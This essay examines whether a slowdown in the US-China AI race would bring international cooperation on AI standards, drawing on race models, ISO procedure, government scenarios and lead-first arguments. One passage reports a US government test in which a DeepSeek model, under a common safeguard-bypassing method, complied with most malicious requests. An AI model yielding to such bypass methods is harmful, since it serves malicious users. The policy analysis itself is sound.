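# Will the AI race give way to international cooperation on standards once it slows?

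## The claim and its terms

The AI race is the competition, mainly between the United States and China and between their leading companies, in which each side speeds up for fear of falling behind. The companies compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The governments compete over the chips and data centres that supply compute, the computing power needed to train and run those models. Diplomats and officials have been trying to write common rules for AI, but they have produced little that binds the two leading powers, and many writers blame the race. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, says that US-Chinese competition has brought discussions of global AI governance to a standstill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same pattern in domestic law, where every major player says it supports responsible AI but puts off concrete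 constraints to avoid falling behind.

The claim predicts that when competitive pressure in AI eases, agreeing on common international standards will become the main task of AI policy. It assumes that the race is what prevents agreement, so a slower race should make agreement possible.

### Three claims in one sentence

The prediction makes three claims:

1. The race will slow.
2. Cooperation on standards will then become the dominant agenda of AI policy.
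3. The slowdown will be the cause of that cooperation.

Each part of the claim can be false while the others are true. Washington and Beijing could adopt common tests without slowing the race. The race could slow and governments could lose interest in AI, as they do with many subjects that stop being urgent. Or a serious accident could frighten both governments into stopping the race and signing an agreement, in which case the slowdown would not have caused the agreement. A more modest, conditional version of the claim is that a slowdown would help cooperation if it came. Someone who expects the race to run for decades can still believe this.

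A slowdown here means a lasting fall in competitive pressure, whatever its cause, rather than slower technical progress. The two governments could stop fearing each other's models while the models keep improving, or go on fearing them after progress stalls. The Strategist, the commentary site of an Australian defence think tank, points out that AI development has no definitive finish line, unlike the space race, which had clear milestones and endpoints. Observers will therefore have to infer a slowdown from how much companies spend, how long they hold models back for testing, and whether governments loosen or tighten their controls on chips.

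"Dominant" needs a threshold too, or almost any summit would confirm the prediction. A reasonable threshold would require the rival powers themselves, not only their allies, to write the same tests or specifications into law, purchasing rules or licences. It would also require this cooperation to outweigh the measures each power takes to try to stay ahead of the other, such as export controls and subsidies.

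Events in November 2026 fell well short of cooperation on standards. After meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody said what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

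Similar wording in official documents is also weak evidence. Researchers at the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) in Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. Accounts of US-Chinese rivalry had led them to expect fragmentation, but they found shared priorities. Stating a shared priority, however, falls far short of setting a test that companies must pass before they can sell a model.

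### Five ways the pressure could ease

Much depends on why the race slows, because each cause would leave the rivals in a different position.

Technical progress could level off. If it did while the United States and China were close, neither would have much to gain from rushing or much to fear if the other rushed. They have been close. Lee (2026), in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026. After a plateau, companies would still compete for customers, but more on price and reliability than on reaching a decisive capability first.

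Investment could collapse. American companies would probably lose funding first, since the United States leads in private investment, as Lee also notes. The technology would remain as promising, or as threatening, as before. A government that saw AI as a matter of national survival might replace the lost private money with public money, and the race would then resume with fewer companies and more state direction.

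One side could gain a secure lead, which would ease the pressure on the leader but not on the follower. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this asymmetry between rival firms. In the model, a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, representing something like the state of research on keeping AI systems under control, and each firm is tracked by how far its capabilities exceed that threshold. Under the strategy the paper studies, a firm that is behind always races. The firm in front races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold and race otherwise. The players are profit-seeking companies, though the paper suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, a country with a secure lead would be willing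 to discuss standards, largely on its own terms, while the other would have good reason to catch up before negotiating.

The rivals could agree to slow down. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* describes the serious form of this proposal, a conditional slowdown that would begin when AI crosses agreed risk thresholds and cover only the most capable systems. It would rely on verification, meaning that the few actors able to build such systems would check whether the others were keeping the agreement. The institute doubts that states would trust one another enough to try it.

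Even if countries did cooperate, the cooperation might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which the United States and China stop advancing capabilities and continue safety research, and its results depend heavily on the cost of monitoring. If that cost is halved, cooperation can be sustained until almost the thirty-second month, but doubling it rules cooperation out from the start. The prediction also assumes that a slowdown leads to cooperation, whereas in this model the agreement comes first and causes the slowdown. The slowdown could at most make room for further agreements.

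Finally, an accident could force a halt. Both countries might stop, or only the one where the accident happened might stop while the other continued. Each might also suspect the other of causing it. The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel, through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, and it would be most useful then. But a halt caused by fear is a poor test of whether a calmer slowdown would lead to cooperation, because fear could explain any common standards that followed as well as the slowdown could.

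A plateau in AI progress is the clearest test of the prediction because it eases competitive pressure on both sides at once. It also means that any cooperation that follows can't be attributed to an earlier treaty or disaster.

### Three kinds of agreement

People use "standards" loosely in AI policy, and the word can cover agreements with very little in common.

A compatibility standard is a shared specification that lets products, data or systems from different makers work together. The current AI example is a protocol that lets agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, identify themselves to other companies' agents and deal with them securely. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an initiative on trust and identity for such agents, sees room for Chinese, American and European firms to develop these protocols together, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI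 cooperation* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

A testing standard is a shared way to measure or report what an AI system can do and how safe it is. It would specify, for example, which tasks a model receives, what tools it may use, how many attempts count and how the tester reports the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, a group of government testing bodies, has started by listing key practices and open questions, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has publicised the list.

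The United States and China have so far been less ambitious. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange does not oblige either country to use the other's test.

An agreement on limits is a promise not to build, train or deploy certain systems, or to do so only under set conditions. Bessent gave an example on 20 November 2026, after the Trump-Xi meeting. He said the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, which would continue.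 A promise like this is closer to arms control than to standardisation. So if a forecast of "international standards" came true only for agent protocols, anyone who had hoped for limits would be disappointed. Trump's "joint guardrails" could be any of the three.

### How a standard is made and how it becomes binding

Standards bodies write technical standards by agreement among their members. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, works across most industries, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology. Members of both represent countries, usually through a national standards organisation. ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and also writes standards. Its member states are represented by their governments.

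ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42. According to its parent committee, SC 42 has an American chair, an American committee manager and a Chinese convener for one of its working groups (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Americans and Chinese already draft documents together on this committee.

ISO takes a standard through six stages:

1. **Proposal.** The national bodies that participate in the committee vote for three months on whether to take up the work. A simple majority must approve, and at least five members must offer active support and nominate experts.
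2. **Preparation.** A working group of experts writes drafts. These experts act as individuals, not as delegates of their countries.
3. **Committee.** The draft goes to the national bodies, which comment and vote until they reach consensus.
4. **Enquiry.** All ISO member bodies may comment and vote over three months.
5. **Approval.** The members hold a final yes-or-no vote lasting two months.
6. **Publication.** ISO's central secretariat issues the text.

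Consensus in this setting means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest, and it does not require unanimity. At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If thirty participating members vote and nobody else does, a draft passes with seven votes against it but fails with eight. The United States and China have one vote each, so neither can veto a standard alone, but either could block one by persuading enough other members to vote against it.

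The procedure is slow. Three of the votes alone take eight months, not counting drafting. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, complains that the ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management took far too long, at four to five years.

A published standard is voluntary, but it gains force when someone with power over a market uses it. The clearest legal example is in the European Union. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, have a joint AI committee that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the committee also considers international standards, including those of SC 42, for adoption in Europe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and, if the two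 match, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For example, Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for AI, on 12 July 2026, and that it became applicable under the Act on 14 October.

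Government purchasing is another route. In the United States, CAISI, a centre within NIST, tests advanced models and helps industry write voluntary standards. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration recast it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the president has since ordered agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre's official name is now CAISSI. It has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate AI products at the point of purchase. Suppliers that want these contracts therefore have a commercial reason to do well in the evaluations, even though no law requires them to take part.

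Trade rules indirectly encourage countries to use international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members should base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and suit the purpose. A country may have to justify departing from an ISO or IEC standard if doing so hampers imports.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes many of the country's standards on AI security. Some Chinese national standards are recommendations, and others are mandatory. For a testing standard to reach the threshold for "dominant", the same test would have to appear in, for example, both a mandatory Chinese standard and American purchasing rules.

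### Four views

Supporters of the prediction think the race keeps governments from agreeing on common standards, so they expect cooperation to follow once the pressure eases. Others answer that one side must first secure a lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, finds this concern in both Trump and the more cautious Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. A third group expects agreement to come from shared danger rather than calm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, argues that cooperation becomes realistic once the leading nations understand the risks of racing. A fourth group sees standards as part of the rivalry. They can cite the mission statement on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

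## The view that cooperation follows once pressure eases

Chatham House and others argue that the AI race blocks common rules. The further claim that standards will take over AI policy once the race slows rests on work mostly about other questions: why racing developers cut precautions, why ageing industries settle on common designs, and why standards committees cope badly with fast-changing technology.

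### Racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

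A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can take more precautions until these two values are equal, which happens when

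*s* = *d* / *e*.

If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can afford complete safety. A few values show how a closer contest lowers safety:

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The model also gives the average risk of disaster when capabilities vary at random. For two teams with an enmity of 1, that risk is 67 percent if the gap between the best and worst possible capability equals the gap between full safety and none. It rises to 83 percent with five teams and falls to 42 percent with two teams and half the enmity.

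This is good support for the claim that less hostile competitors take more care, but it complicates the case that a plateau would help. A plateau would probably leave the United States and China close together, and a leader with a small lead takes less care. Any improvement would therefore have to come from lower enmity. Supporters can answer that a plateau would reduce enmity, because coming second matters less when nobody expects a decisive capability.

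The model also applies to testing standards, since rivals would learn from common tests how capable each other's systems are. Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capabilities, not even their own. But real companies know something about their own systems, and from that starting point the effect of sharing results depends on enmity. In the two-team example, disclosure leaves the average risk at 67 percent when enmity is 1, but cuts it from 56 to 42 percent when enmity is 0.5. So rivals who fear each other less gain more from comparing results, as the prediction requires.

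However, the model contains no governments, treaties or standards bodies, and every team is equally hostile to every other. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. Cooperation would again come before the slowdown.

### Racing and international pledges

Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* extends the argument from companies to governments. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should win the race first and regulate afterwards. Governments that think this way are wary of binding limits that might restrain them more than their rival. According to Abiri, Washington rejects a global pause or strict caps on frontier models, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. Beijing endorses general principles but warns against any framework that might contain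 its progress.

Abiri argues that international pledges are weak as a result. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, contains by Abiri's count one binding commitment, to meet again. The G7's Hiroshima Process asks companies to report voluntarily on the risks of their advanced models. Abiri sees a similar pattern inside China, where the government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the final version of its 2023 generative AI rules but kept the security assessments and strict content controls.

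The article shows that officials and companies often cite the race as their reason for avoiding commitments, but not that they would accept commitments without the race. Companies that dislike regulation would look for another argument, and some obstacles have little to do with speed. Chatham House notes that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Those weights would still be valuable secrets after a slowdown.

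### Mature industries and common rules

Even if governments became willing to sign agreements, someone would have to want common standards enough to develop them. Supporters of this view expect companies to want them as the industry matures.

In 1978 William Abernathy and James Utterback published a model of how manufacturing industries develop, which Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, later restated. It has three phases:

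1. **Fluid.** Companies change their products often and compete on performance. Customers cannot yet say precisely what they want, so nobody agrees on how to measure a good product. Profit margins are high.
2. **Transitional.** Users gain experience, their needs become clearer, and at least one design becomes stable enough to make in large numbers.
3. **Specific.** A dominant design emerges, meaning a form of the product that most makers adopt. A few large companies remain, improvements become small, and competition shifts towards price.

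Utterback's examples of dominant designs include the sealed cooling unit in home refrigerators and the standardised diesel locomotive. *Interaction of design hierarchies* (Clark, 1985) describes the same change, in which "technological diversity gives way to standardization". The stabilising of performance measures matters most for testing standards, because a committee can write a lasting test only when people broadly agree on what it should measure.

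Scholars agree more on the general pattern than on what explains it. *Toward a Systematic Framework for Research on Dominant Designs, Technological Innovations* (2005) reviewed the empirical studies and found that they disagreed about what causes dominant designs. The pattern also fits AI poorly, since current frontier models already share a basic architecture, the transformer, and this has not eased competition. And a dominant design can emerge from the market without any agreement between governments.

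The commercial case for agreement on standards is stronger when a company exports. A company that sells one model in ten countries, each with its own compulsory safety test, must pay for ten evaluations, perhaps build several versions, and repeat much of the work after each major update. If all ten countries accepted a single test, the company would pay for one evaluation instead of ten. That saving matters more as price competition reduces profits, which gives the company more reason to lobby for a single test.

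American AI companies have already argued for uniform rules at home. In submissions to the federal government in 2025, OpenAI complained about a "patchwork" of proposed AI rules, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. But both companies cited competition with other countries, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government, so they may mainly want weak rules.

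AI companies also face less commercial pressure to adopt common standards than companies in many other industries. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, concentrating on standards for fairness in language models. They point out that railways need a common gauge so that their tracks connect, but most AI models do not have to work together. Most AI standards are meant to reduce harm or make national rules compatible, and companies usually need outside pressure to adopt such standards. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent from the standards bodies.

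The exporter argument therefore holds only once several large markets have made their own tests compulsory, because companies will not lobby for a common test until then. If the race has kept governments from requiring tests, there is little to harmonise, and a slowdown would have to lead to national rules before it could lead to international ones.

Tests might then differ between countries because of national laws. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave the example of the American four-fifths rule, a rough check for discrimination. If an employer selects 50 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, which is below four-fifths and may indicate discrimination. The interviewee said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain under its equality laws. Slower AI progress would not remove such a conflict.

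### Standards and a stable technology

Standards bodies also need the technology to stay stable long enough for them to write a standard. ISO standards usually take between 18 and 36 months to write. The ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management, probably ISO/IEC 23894, took four to five years. OECD (2026) describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance that any organisation can adapt to its own circumstances, so even this long effort produced general advice. Work on ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems, began in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The standard was still a final draft when the undated blog post *AI security standard 27090* reported on it.

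AI has changed enormously over similar periods. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British government planning exercise, cites figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the longest software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. In March 2024 these were tasks that would take a person about four minutes. By February 2026 they were tasks that would take a person 12 hours, or 180 times as long. On ISO's usual schedule, a committee that started writing a test for AI agents in March 2024 would have published it between September 2025 and March 2027, by which time the tasks in its first draft would have been far too easy.

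The delays come largely from the search for consensus, which is also a reason people trust these standards. Roberts and Ziosi heard that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that members had nearly settled. One interviewee estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow compared with AI development, and warn that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their way.

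They conclude that ISO and similar bodies should work on "trailing-edge" issues, which experts already understand fairly well, and leave the newest technical questions to others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about risk management. It finds that international standards offer a mature vocabulary and structure, tested over decades of use, but that they are often abstract and change too slowly for frontier AI.

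The best-supported part of the case is that if AI progress slowed, questions now at the leading edge would become familiar, and existing committees could deal with them using existing methods. But lower competitive pressure would not help the committees catch up unless technical progress also slowed.

Roberts and Ziosi also propose a way to develop standards without waiting for the race to slow. Standards bodies would write the general procedure, and government AI institutes or industry groups would write the detailed tests and revise them often. For example, an ISO standard could set out how a company should evaluate a model, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, could supply the current benchmark. If that division of labour works, fast progress is less of an obstacle than the prediction implies.

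### Cooperation in the published scenarios

Two foresight teams have imagined what governments would do if AI progress slowed. The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 and scored international cooperation in each from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict, while a 5 means countries still compete strategically but agree on shared standards for governing AI.

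| Scenario | AI progress | Cooperation | Relations between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 3 | Competition and trade controls, without major escalation |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 2 | Separate American and Chinese spheres of influence |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 5 | Allies share safety standards, with only partial compliance internationally |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 1 | Many countries depend on foreign AI suppliers |
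| Take-Off | Accelerates | 1 | An arms race as tense as the Cold War |

The bottom row fits the prediction, and the office says elsewhere that higher capabilities increasingly drive "arms race" dynamics. The other rows fit less well. Cooperation scores 2 and 3 when progress slows, but it scores highest in a scenario where progress continues and dangerous incidents push countries to cooperate. The standards in that scenario come from allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). An agreement among allies would fall short of the threshold for "dominant".

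Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario called "The Plateau" in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In the scenario, companies run short of good training data, investment dries up, and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. Defence analysts decide that AI will not bring a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades, but the trade war between the United States and China continues. Governments gather support through the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, for a voluntary framework on biosecurity. The United States and China do not write common AI standards.

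The story then has two endings. In the first, AI becomes cheap, useful and ordinary, and new international protocols make biological supplies more secure. In the second, a breakthrough restarts progress, and hackers use freely available models to attack businesses and local governments. The scenario's firmest agreement comes only after these attacks, when the United States, the EU and China hastily pass matching laws that ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

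Scenarios record their writers' judgement and are not evidence of what will happen. AI progress did not stall in 2026, although the Plateau scenario had suggested it might. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios are not predictions, and it gives no probabilities. For the original 2023 set, its team listed 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, removed the implausible ones, and had experts vote for the five that were most diverse and informative. The 2026 update kept most of that framework, so the cooperation scores are largely design choices, and readers cannot infer a correlation from them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* likewise says that its scenarios were chosen partly to provoke thought. Still, both teams were free to imagine a slower AI industry, and neither wrote a scenario in which the United States and China use the slowdown to agree on common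 standards.

### Market share and fading urgency

Equal rivals may compete over something else. In Utterback's mature phase, a few large companies compete on price and market share. The Slow Burn scenario has the same commercial competition, and its governments make more use of trade controls. In Open Frontier, Chinese systems become the usual choice outside the United States and Europe, and China sets the standards in most regions without having to negotiate them. A government whose companies are winning customers this way has little reason to compromise in standards negotiations.

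Supporters can reply that companies often compete for customers while sharing specifications and tests, because none of them gains by paying to repeat the same evaluation. This is plausible for compatibility standards, which companies can largely write themselves, but less convincing for testing standards, because governments decide which tests to accept and can use tests unique to their country to keep foreign products out. How much each side would worry about the other's gains therefore depends on the kind of agreement.

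Falling urgency is a more serious problem for the prediction. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity chooses complete safety without any agreement. Lower pressure therefore makes the teams safer, but it also removes their main safety reason to negotiate. Urgency also falls in the Plateau scenario, where AI-driven cyber capabilities become one priority among many for the two governments. Funding may fall too. In both of the British scenarios in which progress slows, investment cuts hold back safety research, which would leave fewer people to develop the tests that a standard needs.

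The best reply is that technical committees do not depend on presidents and summits. They can continue on modest budgets while politicians turn to other matters, and AI would still be powerful enough to need rules after progress slowed. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all software code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Standards could then become the largest part of AI policy because other, more dramatic parts had shrunk. They would be "dominant" only in a weak sense, which would disappoint people who expect a slowdown to bring a major diplomatic effort.

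The committees would also need the slowdown to last long enough for them to write a standard, which usually takes ISO at least 18 months. In the Plateau's second ending, a breakthrough restarts progress about a year after the stall.

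## The view that one side must first secure a lead

Some writers accept that racing makes cooperation harder but think the pressure will ease only when one side is safely ahead, because neither government can relax while the contest is close. On this view, the United States and its allies should compete harder now and negotiate from strength later.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

The main recent statement of this view is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which describes two ways the world might look in 2028. In the one Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, sell widely because they are cheap, and help China's military break into foreign computer networks.

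Anthropic wants the US government to widen America's lead mainly by limiting China's compute. Export controls already restrict sales of the most advanced chips, but according to Anthropic, Chinese companies smuggle chips in and use others in data centres abroad. It wants the government to close both routes, tighten controls on chipmaking machines, and punish unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also wants faster adoption of AI in the US and more exports of American AI.

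The paper gives only a few sentences to cooperation. Like Abiri, Anthropic thinks a close race discourages both safety precautions and regulation. It also thinks a commanding lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts now, but thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead. The paper gives no example of a country that accepted safety rules because it had fallen behind. It also doesn't specify how large a lead the United States would need before it should stop widening the gap and start negotiating.

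### Earlier versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought an early treaty would fail. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to decide the military balance. Either side could break a treaty by starting a secret crash programme, he argued, and a few months' lead might be enough to win. He considered nuclear arms control in the 1980s more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating and building more.

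Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to have a lead of perhaps two years, so that it could use part of that lead for safety, for example by delaying development for six months at a critical moment. Once an American victory was clear, the United States would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He cited the nuclear non-proliferation regime as the precedent.

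Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits, winning over more and more countries until its isolated adversaries were better off giving up the competition. Amodei called this his current guess at the best approach.

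Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, gives common standards a larger role. Coalition members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their rules on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, so that companies could follow compatible standards and regulators could learn from one another how to measure danger. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which Anthropic says the Chinese government already practises. China could therefore join only by changing how it governs, and until then the plan would produce standards only among allies.

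These texts contain two arguments, either of which could be right without the other. The first is that a lead gives the side in front spare time, which it can spend on safety. The second is that a lead gives it the bargaining power to set terms.

### Slack for safety

A company with a long lead can stop to test a model without losing its place, and a government can require the test without helping a foreign rival to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports this argument, because it sets the leader's safety level at its lead divided by enmity, so a longer lead means more safety. The gain disappears if the effort to get ahead increases enmity in the same proportion. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If export controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the safety level would still be 0.5.

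Another difficulty is that even a two-year American lead over China would not give Anthropic any lead over OpenAI. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. Amodei argued at the same time that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead and give companies more room for care. But when he described what Anthropic would lose by the delay, he was thinking of American competitors. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

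A national lead therefore gives room to slow down only if all the leading American companies have to slow down together. Amodei has asked Congress for rules that would require this. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help develop later ones. Another would let the government block training or deployment when a model's safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities.

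InfoCom also reports that President Trump has answered such proposals by warning that China could catch up. Supporters of a lead-first policy can reply that a larger lead would weaken this excuse. Yet Trump has also used the existing lead as a reason to do less. ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026) reports that he played down calls for regulation while asserting that America was ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has pursued dominance and shown little concern about alignment.

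A lead also does nothing to ease the pressure on the side that is behind. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Anthropic presents these figures as a reason to stay ahead, but if Chinese companies neglect safety partly because they are trying to catch up, a wider gap could make them more careless.

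### Bargaining power

*Against racing to AGI* illustrates the racers' reasoning with a table of payoffs for two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice for each country whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Yet both would be better off if both held back than if both raced.

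A commanding lead is supposed to break this deadlock by giving the country behind more reason to accept a deal. If China expected to gain almost nothing from continuing to race, even an unequal deal would be an improvement. The deal could include things China wants, such as advanced chips or access to the coalition's markets. This is the best explanation of why the weaker side would sign, and it is more convincing for a testing standard that opens a market than for a promise to stop developing the most capable systems.

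Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would give up a technology that he thinks could disable its nuclear forces, and the United States, which would have that technology, would promise in return to leave China alone. China would have to trust the United States, because nothing would hold it to that promise later. *Against racing to AGI* argues that countries have a reason to attack a rival before it builds decisive AI, especially if the rival cannot credibly commit to not dominating them. China would therefore have the most reason to attack at the time when Aschenbrenner would offer the deal.

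Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would start a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might take that risk again if a rival were about to gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner recognises the danger, and proposes the deal partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. So the lead must be large enough to convince China that it cannot win, but not so large that American promises become worthless.

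The stronger side also needs a reason to negotiate. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators that the main question for US policy was how to keep China behind in critical technologies for as long as possible. He also said that the Chinese Communist Party seeks dominance and has no interest in coexistence. If he is right, it is hard to see why China would keep to an agreement it made while it was weak. A government that accepted his advice would have little reason to give up its lead in exchange for an agreement.

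A lead-first policy begins by asking China to accept that its own AI progress is the problem, a premise Beijing has so far publicly rejected. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept this premise. ChinaTechNews reports that after Amodei called for tighter controls in September 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry urged cooperation and warned against confrontation and fear-mongering. This does not settle what China would do if it were two years behind, because governments often change their position when their prospects change.

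Using a lead as slack also reduces the bargaining power it provides. If the United States were 12 months ahead and used six of those months for testing, it would have only a six-month lead left to bargain with.

### How long a lead can last

A lead built on chips should last longer than one built on ideas, because chips are physical, hard to make and easier to count. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Ideas spread much more easily. Aschenbrenner thought someone could explain the essential recipe for an advanced model in a one-hour call, and that Chinese spies could easily get into American laboratories, so he made better security a condition of his plan.

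Distillation creates a conflict within Anthropic's plan. The more widely American companies sell their models, the more chances Chinese companies have to copy them. A company can protect a model by keeping it from the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But it then gives up the worldwide adoption that Anthropic also wants. Anthropic replies that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls would limit copying too.

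In July 2026, two months after Anthropic published its scenarios, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then made its weights available for anyone to download. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that the model ranked above most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The release went against Anthropic's observation that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models private.

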